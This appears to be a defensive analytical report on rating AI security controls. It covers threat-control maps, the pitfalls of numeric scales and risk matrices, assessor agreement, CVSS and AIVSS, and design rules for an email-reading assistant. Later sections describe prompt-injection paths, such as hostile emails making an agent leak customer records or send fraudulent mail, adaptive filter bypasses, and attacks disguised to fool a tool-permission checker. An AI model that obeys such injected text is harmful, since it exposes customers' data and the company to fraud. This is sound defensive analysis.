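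*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US non-profit MITRE, links AI threats to controls in NIST's catalogue for federal systems. The OWASP AI Exchange, a guide from the software security community OWASP, groups controls by whether the threat arises during development, through use of the model, or from attacks on the running system. Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), briefly describes each control and lists the risks it addresses and who can put it in place. The research organisation RAND lists the threats that each control mitigates and explains in a sentence why the control is relevant.

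| Map | States that a control is relevant | States how strong it is | Conditions it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | Yes, threat by threat | No rating among its listed outputs, but a discussion of residual risk | Which part of the system the control protects: environment, platform, model or data |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Yes, by groups of controls | No rating in its overview of controls | The stage of the threat, and whether the organisation trains its own model |
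| Google | Yes, risk by risk | No | Who can implement it, with some design advice |
| RAND | Yes, threat by threat | No | Whether the AI goes into internal or external products |

These conditions help the team choose controls. For example, the company uses a ready-made model, so it can start from the OWASP diagram for organisations that do no training. Kressel and colleagues also describe a condition that many teams could miss, which is whether the model changes when it handles sensitive data. A model that runs locally and does not change cannot later leak the data as a result of handling it. If the model does change, the organisation must treat the model itself as sensitive, because someone may be able to extract the data by questioning it. If the company later trained its assistant on customer emails, the model would become another asset to protect.

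None of these conditions describes the attacker's skill or the number of attempts the control must withstand, the two details that changed measured success rates most in the attack tests.

A long list of threats beside a control is therefore no evidence that the control works well. In RAND's table for internal products, regular monitoring of the model's interactions covers 19 threats, strict input validation covers 11, and restricting the model's access to networks and internal services covers four. Monitoring covers so many threats because it can detect almost any misuse, though possibly only after the records have leaked. Restricting access covers few threats but can remove an attack path altogether.

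Google's map has a similar limitation. Apart from the controls it applies to all risks, it lists eight for "Sensitive Data Disclosure", including telling users about AI risks and limiting an agent's permissions. Both get the same entry, though in deployment B the permission limit cut the expected loss by 99% and a notice to users would not stop a stranger's email.

A team can also miss a strong control by searching under the wrong threat. Google's page lists input validation, output validation, and adversarial training and testing under "Prompt Injection". It lists agent permissions under "Rogue Actions" and "Sensitive Data Disclosure" because they limit what an injection can do rather than prevent it. RAND likewise does not list prompt injection beside its restriction on the model's access. The team should look up each attack path's harmful result as well as its method.

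The wording of a map from controls to threats can make a relevant control sound effective. RAND says strict input validation "ensures that harmful or sensitive data inputs are detected and filtered out", which describes what the control is meant to do. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass three of four injection filters more than 90% of the time, so the team should not copy "ensures" into its own table.

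### What happens when labels become numbers

Because the maps don't include the strength of each control, in some methods analysts rate each control in words, and the words are then replaced with numbers. Léveillé and Jaskolka (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection*, adapted their values from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scheme for scoring software flaws. Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria (2022), in *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph*, used a number for each rating that gives the share of risk remaining, so the share removed is one minus that number. The table converts all the scales to the share of risk removed.

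| Rating | Léveillé and Jaskolka | Buczkowski and colleagues | Jawad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | Not used |
| Medium or partial | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| High | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Very high | 90% | 90% | Not used |

The scales look almost the same, but the small difference at "low" can reverse a decision even when the evidence about the controls is identical. Suppose the company can afford either two controls that it rates low or one that it rates medium, which removes 50% of the risk on both scales. If the effects of the two low controls combine independently, they remove 1 − (1 − 0.2)² = 36% of the risk on Léveillé and Jaskolka's scale, so the medium control is better. On the scale of Buczkowski and colleagues, they remove 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 51%, so the two low controls are slightly better. With an expected loss of $400,000 a year, the two low controls would leave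 $256,000 on the first scale and $196,000 on the second, while the medium control would leave $200,000 on both.

Buczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their effectiveness values reflect analysts' opinions. For example, they rated yearly software updates low and monthly updates medium because attacks on industrial systems are often custom-made and updates may not detect them. That is a sensible reason for a low rating, but it doesn't explain why a low rating should mean 30% effectiveness.

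Léveillé and Jaskolka reply that they checked and found their results were not sensitive to the values, but they omit the details for lack of space. Their worked example, a government finance system, is small enough to recalculate. The method adds up how well each affordable set of controls protects whatever the attacker is likely to target, and recommends the set with the highest total. In three of the four scenarios, the recommendation stays the same for any value of "low" below "medium". In the fourth, where the attacker targets everything, the winning set scores 3.647 and the runner-up 3.643. Lowering "low" from 0.20 to 0.18 reverses their order, so the analyst would buy a control on who can use the system's functions instead of one on where its data can flow.

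The top of a scale is just as arbitrary. Jawad and colleagues allow no control to remove more than 80% of a risk, because even the strictest mechanism can fail. Léveillé and Jaskolka stop at 90% for a similar reason, and Jaskolka is an author of both papers. For a control with the best possible rating in deployment B, an 80% ceiling leaves an expected loss of $80,000 a year and a 90% ceiling leaves $40,000. Neither ceiling suits a control such as removing the assistant's ability to send email, which stops it from emailing records to a stranger. A ceiling also doesn't prevent overly optimistic ratings, since a weak filter could still receive the full 80%.

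Jawad and colleagues defend such numbers more carefully. They assign 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to low, moderate and high likelihoods, and explain that a calculated likelihood of 0.88 is only useful for comparison with other attacks in the same analysis and does not mean an 88% probability. They argue that using 0.25 and 0.75 for low and high would change the results slightly but keep the attacks in the same order.

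That isn't always true. Suppose an attacker can reach a goal in three independent ways, each with a low likelihood. The formula that Jawad and colleagues use puts the likelihood that at least one works at 27% if low means 0.1, and at 58% if low means 0.25. A goal with a single moderate path stays at 50%, so which goal ranks as more likely to be reached depends on the number assigned to low. Multiplying labels requires real distances between the levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't have.

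Publishing every value lets other people check the work. Jawad and colleagues score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by a weighted average of its impacts. That average cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed the likelihood. Yet their table gives tampering with records in transit a likelihood of 0.1 and a score of 0.11. The formula gives 0.03 for that risk and 0.11 for another listed at 0.03, so the two scores were probably swapped. With the scores corrected, cryptography falls from 0.21 to 0.14 on their measure of effectiveness, and input validation, at 0.19, takes first place. Access control rises from 0.07 to 0.13.

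### What risk matrices get wrong

Keeping ratings in words avoids false precision, but a risk matrix still combines them, and the combination can mislead. Louis Anthony Cox set out the main criticisms in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

Cox showed that a risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose one attack path in deployment B leads to 0.9 successful attacks a year at $900,000 each, an expected annual loss of $810,000. Another leads to 1.1 a year at $110,000 each, an expected annual loss of $121,000. Both paths have high impact under the team's definitions. The first has low likelihood, so it is rated medium, and the second has medium likelihood, so it is rated high. The team would therefore start with the second path, even though its expected loss is about a seventh of the first path's.

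Such reversals are most likely when the frequent risks are small and the rare ones large. Cox found that in that case matrices can do worse than random choice. A coin toss would rank the two paths correctly half the time, but the matrix always ranks them wrongly. Security risks may often follow this pattern, since crude hostile emails are common and skilled attacks on valuable data are rare.

Matrices also hide differences within a band, which is a serious problem for judging controls. The filter in the earlier example halves the number of successful attacks in deployment B from two a year to one. That saves $200,000 a year, but one and two are both in the "medium" band, so the risk is still rated high. A much weaker control that reduced successes from 1.1 a year to 0.9 would lower the risk rating to medium, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that it moves the risk down a level.

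Ratings also depend on how assessors interpret the inputs. The team's experts thought that a successful attack would cost between $40,000 and $1 million. An assessor would rate the impact medium if they had a mild case in mind and high if they had the worst case in mind. Cox pointed out that people can give opposite ratings to the same risk in this way. The way a team divides up attack paths can also change the ratings. If it splits the email path into four by type of sender, each with an average of one successful attack every two years, the rating drops from high to medium for each path, although the total loss is unchanged.

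There is still a good case for using ratings to decide what needs attention first. Jawad and colleagues chose numbers for their own method because they consider low, medium and high ratings highly subjective, but they accept that qualitative methods are easier to apply and explain. Léveillé and Jaskolka argue that analysts cannot realistically predict exact probabilities of attack but can make informed assumptions about which parts of a system attract attackers.

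Triage also requires less accuracy than a purchase decision. In the team's matrix, the high-impact band covers a factor of ten, from $100,000 to $1 million. If two paths in that band have low and medium likelihood, the matrix can put them in the wrong order only when their expected losses differ by less than a factor of ten. The expected losses of $1,000 a year in deployment A and $400,000 a year in deployment B differ by far more, and the matrix correctly rates A low and B high. The team can therefore rely on the matrix to decide to look at B first, but it should go back to the attack tests to compare two filters.

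### How far assessors agree

Triage by judgement also requires that competent assessors put roughly the same risks at the top. Miller, Appleby and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, tested this with UK government security specialists. In a pilot, six experts studied a realistic government system and together identified ten ways to attack it. Each expert then independently ranked the ten attacks by how hard they would be to carry out undetected.

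The experts' rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's W of 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), compared with 0.12 for six random rankings. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.78 between two experts. They reached this agreement without details of the exact software, so they lacked much of the relevant information.

Miller and colleagues also compared each expert with the group average and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.96. These figures overstate how much the experts agreed, because each expert's own ranking makes up a sixth of the average. One of the random rankings reached a correlation of 0.75 with the average of its own group.

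The agreement in the pilot is probably a best case. The six experts worked for the same agency, knew this type of system well and had just reviewed it together. They also only had to rank attacks, which is easier than deciding whether a control's effect is "medium" or "high". In the main exercise, 39 experts assessed a system independently. Miller and colleagues conclude that individual assessments varied, but that combining them produced a coherent consensus. A company with two assessors would benefit little from averaging. It can still have both rate the risks separately before they talk, and keep both sets of ratings, because a disagreement often points to a vague definition or an unstated assumption.

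A consensus may also fail to match what happens in practice. OWASP bases its list of the top ten risks for language model applications largely on a vote among practitioners. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the votes of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 public incident records. The rankings agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa was about 0.20, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and its 90% interval included zero.

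The practitioners may still be right, because they voted on importance, which includes how much harm a risk can do, while the records only show how often something was reported. About 95% of the records came from databases of software vulnerabilities, so most of them describe flaws rather than losses. Language models sorted the records into categories, and the share they sorted correctly ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for attacks on the stores in which AI systems look up documents. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project, report that the 2026 list gives the vote three times the weight of the incident data. The company can use the list as a reminder of what to consider, but the order of its entries is weak evidence about deployment B.

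Assessors often doubt their own ratings. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), 73 people scored software flaws using CVSS and said they were confident in 39% of their 1,924 valid assessments. The professionals among them were confident in 48% of theirs. A rating table that records only "medium" leaves out this doubt, so the team should also record how sure the assessor was and what evidence would change the rating.

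Stricter scoring rules have had mixed results in getting raters to agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight raters using a fixed rubric chose the same severity band in 92.3% of comparisons. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scoring controls gave the same score only 60% of the time.

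## Scoring controls by fixed rules

Two assessors may rate the same control differently because they looked at different evidence, interpreted "medium" differently, or combined their ratings differently. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, by Huang, Halak and Kang, tries to prevent these differences. It lists the files an assessor may look at, defines every score in writing, and uses a program to combine the scores. "Deterministic" means that the same scores always produce the same result.

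### From project files to attack feasibility

Huang and colleagues define 62 controls and score each from 0 to 3. The table shows three of them.

| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions of outside software | Versions can change freely | Some fixed | Fixed but not verified | Fixed and verified |
| Access control on the API | None | Basic login | Roles or limited scopes | Least privilege and multi-factor authentication |
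| Filter on language model input | None | Manual rules | Hybrid or limited | Continuous and verified |

For the first control, the assessor opens only certain files, such as the project's list of required packages. If those files are missing or lack the needed evidence, the score is 0, so a 0 can mean either that the control is missing or that the evidence is somewhere else.

The last row would apply to the company's filter. The levels in that row describe how the company runs it, and none refers to the share of attacks that get through. Depending on what counts as "verified", a filter could score 3 and still fail against an adaptive attacker.

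The next step links controls to attacks through MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and the mitigations for each. Huang and colleagues used only version 5.1.1, from November 2025. A later version might add a mitigation to some technique and change a project's result even though nobody had changed the project.

ATLAS describes mitigations in general terms, so somebody has to decide which controls count as evidence for each one. Huang and colleagues label these controls either mandatory or compensating, and a program combines their scores:

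Mitigation strength = the lower of the weakest mandatory score and the strongest compensating score

Suppose one mitigation for deployment B has two mandatory controls, access control with a score of 3 and an input filter with a score of 1. It also has two compensating controls, a check on outgoing email with a score of 2 and monitoring with a score of 0. The weakest mandatory score is 1 and the strongest compensating score is 2, so the mitigation strength is the lower of the two, 1. Improving the outgoing email check to 3 would leave the strength at 1. Improving the input filter to 3 instead would raise the strength to 2, because the outgoing email check would then be the limit.

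Compensating controls can substitute for one another, but not for a weak mandatory control. This rule makes sense if an attack succeeds whenever any mandatory control fails, but not if one control can stop the attack alone. Restricting the assistant to the open case cut deployment B's expected loss by 99% without a filter, yet in this example the mitigation would stay at 1 until somebody improved the filter.

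Finally, the program gives each attack technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for the attacker. Core mitigations block something the attack depends on, and optional ones, such as monitoring, add further protection. If c is the strength of the weakest core mitigation and o is the strength of the weakest optional one, the rules amount to:

Feasibility = the larger of 3 − c and 2 − o, but never below 0

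If the mitigation in the example is the only core one and the optional ones are strong, improving the filter lowers feasibility from 2 to 1. A core mitigation with a strength of 0 always makes feasibility 3.

Huang and colleagues stress that feasibility is not a probability. They assume the attacker already has the necessary access and can keep trying, and they don't estimate how often anyone will try. The levels are also ordinal, so the team can't use them as p in the expected-loss formula.

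### Five projects before and after hardening

Huang and colleagues applied the rules to five open-source AI projects and 54 attack techniques. They multiplied each technique's feasibility by an impact of 2 and added the results, so the highest possible total was 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. They then changed the scores of eight controls to 3, without changing the projects, and recalculated.

| Project | Total before | Total after | Fall | Techniques at feasibility 3, before and after |
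|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 7% | 19 and 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 9% | 25 and 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 14% | 30 and 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 14% | 42 and 38 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 18% | 54 and 43 |

The cassava example, a small demonstration that classifies photographs of leaves, scored 0 on every control and so began at the maximum.

The worst case, the highest value for any single technique, stayed at 6 in all five projects. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a lower total may not make much difference. KServe's total fell by 14 points only because seven techniques moved from feasibility 1 to 0; the 28 techniques at levels 2 and 3 didn't move. Huang and colleagues treat the total as a rough summary and give more weight to the number of techniques at each level, which avoids arithmetic on ordinal labels.

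Exactly nine techniques had a feasibility of 0 after hardening in each project. In the cassava example, every control outside the eight still scored 0, so the eight alone must have brought the nine techniques down to 0. That part of the improvement follows from the mapping between controls and attacks, and would appear in any project where all eight controls apply.

In a second test, Huang and colleagues copied KServe and vLLM and added two controls to each: an automatically generated list of software components and an automatic security scan of the code. One technique out of 54 moved from feasibility 1 to 0 in each project, which lowers each total by 2 points. The framework therefore responds to real changes in a project's files. Nobody attacked the old and new versions, so the test doesn't show whether attacks became harder.

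### How far two assessors agreed

The program always gives the same output for the same control scores, but people still have to assign those scores. A second assessor independently scored 15 controls in each of KServe and vLLM, using only the permitted files. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and differed by at most one level in 29 (96.7%).

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Both assessors gave a lot of zeros, 13 in one case and 12 in the other. If they had assigned their scores at random but kept the same number of each, they would have agreed about 32% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

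κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.41.

This version counts a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same as one between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. The assessors' scores differed by 0.433 levels on average, while chance would produce an average difference of 1.038, so the linear-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.433/1.038 = 0.58. Squaring the differences first gives large disagreements even more weight and produces a kappa of 0.73. All three values describe the same 30 pairs of scores, so anyone who reports kappa should state which version they used.

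Huang and colleagues argue that one-level differences are unlikely to change the final results much, but they don't recalculate feasibility with the second assessor's scores. There is reason to doubt their argument, because in 7 of the 12 disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't, and a 0 can push a technique to maximum feasibility. The largest disagreement was over KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. Many disagreements involved controls that a project's documents described but no file showed in operation.

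The assessors then reviewed their disagreements together and kept the lower score where the evidence was still ambiguous. Yet the scores used in the five-project test match the first assessor's in all 30 cases, including five where the second assessor's score was lower. Either the assessors decided that the evidence clearly supported the higher score in all five, or the published scores don't reflect their review.

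*AgentStripes* (2026) rates AI agents on many capabilities and combines the ratings into one overall level. Its results show that a few disagreements over individual ratings can change that level. In 22 comparisons, separate panels of judges rated the same agent from separately prepared files of evidence. Where both panels rated a capability, they agreed exactly 84.1% of the time and within one level 99.8% of the time, but they reached the same overall level in only 11 of the 22 comparisons. When new panels used the same evidence file, the overall level matched in all eight repeats. Collecting the evidence may therefore be a bigger source of disagreement than judging it. In more than half of the rating differences across the 22 comparisons, one panel had rated a capability and the other had left it unassessed.

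The permitted-file list of Huang and colleagues should help with this problem but doesn't remove it. Even with it, their two assessors agreed on only 7 of 15 scores for KServe and 11 of 15 for vLLM.

### What the 302 formal checks prove

With 15 controls and four possible scores for each, there are more than a billion combinations. Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for a combination that breaks a stated rule and can prove that none exists. They ran 302 checks of four kinds, and all of them passed:

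- **Bounds (86 checks):** every mitigation strength and feasibility level stays between 0 and 3.
- **Completeness (54):** every combination of scores gives a feasibility level for every technique.
- **Order (108):** if several rules match, the program uses the one with the highest feasibility.
- **Direction (54):** improving a control never makes an attack more feasible.

These guarantees are useful because people would rightly stop trusting a method that raised a company's risk rating when the company improved its access control. But the checks cover only the logic of the rules. If somebody had mistakenly listed a software inventory as the core defence against prompt injection, all 302 checks could still pass, and a company could lower the rated feasibility of prompt injection by updating its inventory.

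A program giving the same score every time is also different from people agreeing on a score. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found that three of the four agent benchmarks he examined are scored by a single deterministic rule. He concluded that their inter-rater reliability is undefined because there is no second rater to compare.

### How the mapping changes the result

The rules for combining controls are a choice, and Huang and colleagues tested two alternatives. A strict mapping makes every control mandatory, so the lowest score determines the mitigation's strength. A permissive mapping lets any control substitute for any other, so the highest score determines it. The four scores in the deployment B example (3, 1, 2 and 0) give a strength of 1 under the original mapping, 0 under the strict one and 3 under the permissive one.

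| Mapping | KServe, before and after | Cassava example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 198 and 184 (7% fall) | 324 and 266 (18% fall) |
| Strict | 324 and 324 (no change) | 324 and 324 (no change) |
| Permissive | 192 and 172 (10% fall) | 324 and 248 (23% fall) |

Under the strict mapping, all five projects have the maximum total before and after hardening, because at least one control that every technique depends on still scores 0. KServe, the best of the five, therefore gets the same total as a demonstration with no visible controls. The original and permissive mappings put the projects in the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than the size of any improvement.

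Huang and colleagues suggest first trying a mapping on a few typical projects. If, for example, more than 90% of techniques have maximum feasibility in most of those projects, the mapping is too strict to be useful. This check can identify mappings that don't distinguish between projects, but it can't show which of the remaining mappings best reflects how attacks succeed.

### What the public files left out

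Huang and colleagues used only evidence that anyone can check, so they could score just 15 of their 62 controls from public files. Companies usually record supplier reviews, incident exercises and similar work in private documents. None of those 15 controls was specific to language models, so the study contains no score for a prompt injection filter. A company's team could score more of the controls by using its private records, but an outside auditor would need access to those records to repeat the assessment.

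A visible file can also be weak evidence. For access control, the permitted files were a project's introductory text, security policy and documentation. These can describe a control that isn't switched on in a particular deployment. Trying to read a record without permission would provide better evidence.

Huang and colleagues also gave every technique in every project an impact of 2, or "major", because public code doesn't show what data a deployment holds or who depends on it. With impact fixed, any change in the totals came from the controls, but the totals did not reflect how sensitive the data was. If every control scored the same in deployments A and B, they would get identical results, even though B's expected loss without a filter is 400 times A's.

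In practice, the system's owner would set the impact of each technique. Huang and colleagues recommend recording a range when people disagree and reporting the higher value. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but it makes part of the result depend on judgement again.

### Disagreement over a fixed formula

CVSS, the standard scheme for scoring software flaws, has used fixed formulas for years, so there is much more evidence about how consistently people apply it. In version 3.1, an assessor chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether the attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns them into a severity score from 0 to 10.

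For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. The users disagreed most about "scope", which records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. On each of the five flaws analysed for this metric, about 60% chose one answer and 40% the other, which is close to no agreement.

The official CVSS documentation settles some of these questions. For example, it classifies one common type of web flaw as requiring user interaction because the victim has to visit a page, but only 58% of participants gave that answer. About 30% had never read the documentation. Participants who consulted it while scoring tended to be more accurate, but years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. A team that writes its own scoring rules should therefore put the definitions on the scoring form.

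Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws. Wunder and colleagues found that 68% of these participants changed a severity rating, and 43% of the repeated ratings changed. If the company's team rescored the filter after an update, the score might differ only because an assessor had changed their mind. Scoring the old and new versions in the same session would help.

A formula also can't stop an assessor from choosing inputs to produce the score they want. One participant in the study described picking an unsuitable value for a metric to force the score down to "low". An assessor who has already decided that a filter is good could similarly pick values that give it a favourable score.

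Organisations also disagree about ratings. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared ratings in the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the companies and other bodies that register flaws. For 194 of 266 bodies (73%), the typical flaw had at least one metric on which the two ratings differed. Some bodies gave different ratings to flaws with identical descriptions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different ratings are sometimes correct, because a short description can leave out a detail that matters. They also found that consistency has improved since 2025.

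Switching to a different scoring system can change the result even more than switching assessors. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for prioritising software flaws, including EPSS, which predicts how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. It sorted each system's scores into levels and found a kappa close to zero for every pair of systems, meaning they agreed about as often as expected by chance. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes a comparison of the same four systems on 600 flaws, in which EPSS flagged very few flaws and the other three gave too many a high priority.

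These systems partly measure different things. A high CVSS score and a low EPSS score could both be right for a flaw that is severe but unlikely to attract attackers. Two perfectly repeatable methods can therefore lead to different priorities, so the company has to decide what it wants to know before it chooses a scoring system.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP extends CVSS to AI agents with its Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 starts with a flaw's score under CVSS 4.0, then adds to it if the agent's abilities could make the flaw more harmful. The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory between sessions. The formula is:

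AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × G

C is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten factors. T depends on whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, and is normally 0.97. G represents the controls and is 1 if mitigation is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong.

One of OWASP's examples is an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. This flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7 and a factor sum of 8, so the uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0. The final score without mitigation is 9.7 (critical). Partial mitigation would lower it to 8.1 (high) and strong mitigation to 6.5 (medium).

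The agent's abilities have little effect on the final score because the CVSS score is already close to 10. If the company removed all of the agent's tools and autonomy, the factor sum would fall from 8 to 6, but the final score would fall only from 9.7 to 9.5. The assessor would also have to recalculate the CVSS score, since an agent without tools can do less damage. When the CVSS score is low and the uplift is large, OWASP recommends limiting what the agent can do instead of concentrating on the flaw.

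In OWASP's scoring system, even the strongest mitigation lowers the score by at most 33%. OWASP chose this limit because it thinks no control can eliminate the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It describes the value as provisional, based on the designers' consensus, and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments. OWASP also warns that its scores are ordinal, tells users never to average them, and treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. The limit therefore doesn't mean that controls can remove at most a third of expected loss.

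In *Beyond the Mandate*, eight raters used AIVSS to rate threats to a payment system for AI agents and agreed on 92.3% of severity bands. The two assessors of KServe and vLLM agreed only 60% of the time, but they were giving separate control scores, which are harder to agree on than broad severity bands. Some of the eight raters' agreement could also be due to chance. Two raters who each randomly put five-sixths of threats in one band and the rest in another would agree 72% of the time. If chance agreement were that high, 92.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.72.

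OWASP rates a mitigation as strong only if it is validated and consistently enforced under real operating conditions. Partial mitigation includes controls that nobody has tested against realistic attacks. This rule gives the company a reason to run such tests before rating its filter as strong. But the score is a poor guide to which filter to buy, because a filter that halves the number of successful attacks and one that cuts it by 90% would both get 0.83 if neither had been tested against realistic attacks.

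## Showing which attacks a design rules out

Ratings and scores describe how strong a control is, but a team can sometimes show that an attack path does not exist under stated conditions. If the assistant has no means of sending email, no wording of a hostile email can make it send one. The team can then drop that path from the expected-loss formula without estimating the number of attempts, the attacker's skill or the loss per success.

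### The worst case for deployment B

David C treats a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with few privileges can trick into using its greater privileges. This is why he sets his worst-case rule about tools and advises concentrating on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

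The team can do this analysis for deployment B on paper, removing one ability at a time.

| Design | What an attacker who controls the assistant could still do |
|---|---|
| Deployment B as planned | Send any customer's records to anyone, send fraudulent emails in the company's name, give employees misleading answers |
| No access to records | Send fraudulent emails, forward the email it is reading, give employees misleading answers |
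| No access to records and no outbound email | Give employees misleading answers |

The last row is deployment A, where a successful attack costs $500 instead of $200,000. The design in the middle row stops the leak of customer records but not the fraud. If the company removed outbound email and kept record access, an attacker could still get the assistant to show an employee the wrong customer's records, and the employee might pass them on. Removing record access also means the assistant can't answer questions about an account, and removing outbound email means an employee has to send every reply.

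David C also describes a less drastic rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While reading a customer's email, the assistant could look up only that customer's records, much like the restriction to the open case that cut B's expected loss by 99%. The rule works only if the company knows who wrote the email, and attackers can forge sender addresses.

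An approval step changes the worst case too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. In its example, which closely resembles deployment B, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. Approval limits what the agent can send but doesn't stop it from disclosing the same data through another permitted route.

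### Written instructions and enforced restrictions

The company could tell the model never to send records to strangers, but OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. With an enforced restriction, the email software blocks strangers' addresses whatever the model writes.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to test coding agents with a 278-word rules file and with a gate, an ordinary program that blocks forbidden requests to a test service, and to compare the two. Behind the gate, agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests they made in those steps. With no gate and only a neutral file, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. But a script error kept the gate on at three of the four boundaries whenever the agents had the rules file, so the effect of the rules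 file alone at those three boundaries is unknown.

The file also lowered one agent's performance. Codex CLI's work passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the file but 67.7% with it, because the agent followed a rule that conflicted with the task.

In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured whether risk falls when a defence removes the dangerous material. In one game, the model's input includes a secret belonging to another customer. In another, a tool's output tells the model to use a forbidden tool. A third tests whether a document can make the model print an unwanted marker. They ran eight cases of each game, with and without an attack, on two small Qwen3 models under six conditions, for a total of 576 runs.

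Before each attack run, a program checked whether the secret or the forbidden tool's name was still in the text the model was about to receive. If not, the channel was closed. The table gives successes out of 16, calculated from the published rates.

| Defence | Secret leaked | Channel closed? | Forbidden tool chosen | Channel closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No | 15 | No |
| Markers and a warning around untrusted text | 9 | No | 11 | No |
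| Filter for suspicious lines | 2 | No | 0 | Yes |
| Removal of other customers' data | 0 | Yes | 16 | No |
| Removal of forbidden tools | 3 | No | 0 | Yes |
| All of these combined | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |

Attacks succeeded at least twice wherever the channel was open and never where it was closed. The absence of leaks through a closed channel is nearly guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a secret it never received unless it happens to generate the same one. With so few cases, the rise from 3 leaks to 9 with markers may be due to chance. The marker game adds little evidence, because no attack in it succeeded even without a defence.

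The more useful result is the way Alpay and Alpay split up the remaining risk:

Risk = q × p(open) + (1 − q) × p(closed)

Here q is the share of cases in which the defence fails to close the channel, and the two values of p are the success rates with the channel open and closed. Suppose redaction misses 5% of secrets and the model leaks 56% of the secrets it sees. Even if a closed channel never leaks, the overall leak rate is 5% × 56% = 2.8%. The team can measure q directly, without a skilled attacker, by planting fake records and searching the model's input for them.

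The two models have only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The scoring checked for exact strings, so a paraphrased secret would have counted as safe. Using a larger model could change p(open) but not whether a record is present in the input.

A control outside the model doesn't necessarily rule out an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a program that checks each tool call against a list of permitted ones. On a small open model, Progent lowered attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The check is exact, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during the task, so the list may permit a harmful call.

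Narisetty and colleagues then tried to trick the model that writes the list by disguising the harmful action as routine, and only 2.6% of the attacks succeeded. They suspect that the disguise also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. They didn't try the disguised attack on the undefended agent, so the result can't show how much Progent reduced the attack's success. They work for a company that develops agent-security tools, and they describe the study as preliminary.

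### Two design rules and their costs

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the worst-case analysis into a simple check. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. Deployment B has all three, so it fails. To pass, it could read mail only from trusted senders, lose access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft.

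The rule is easy to apply, but two assessors could disagree about the result. Without record access, B has only two of the properties and passes, although an attacker could send fraudulent emails from the company's address. An assessor who counted the company's email account as a sensitive system would fail the same design. Meta says the rule targets only the most serious consequences of prompt injection and warns that a user may approve a harmful action without looking. It gives no measurements of how much the rule reduces risk or usefulness.

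Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data, for example as "untrusted" or "confidential", and gives the same label to anything derived from it. A program then refuses tool calls that would break the policy, such as one that uses untrusted text to choose a payment account.

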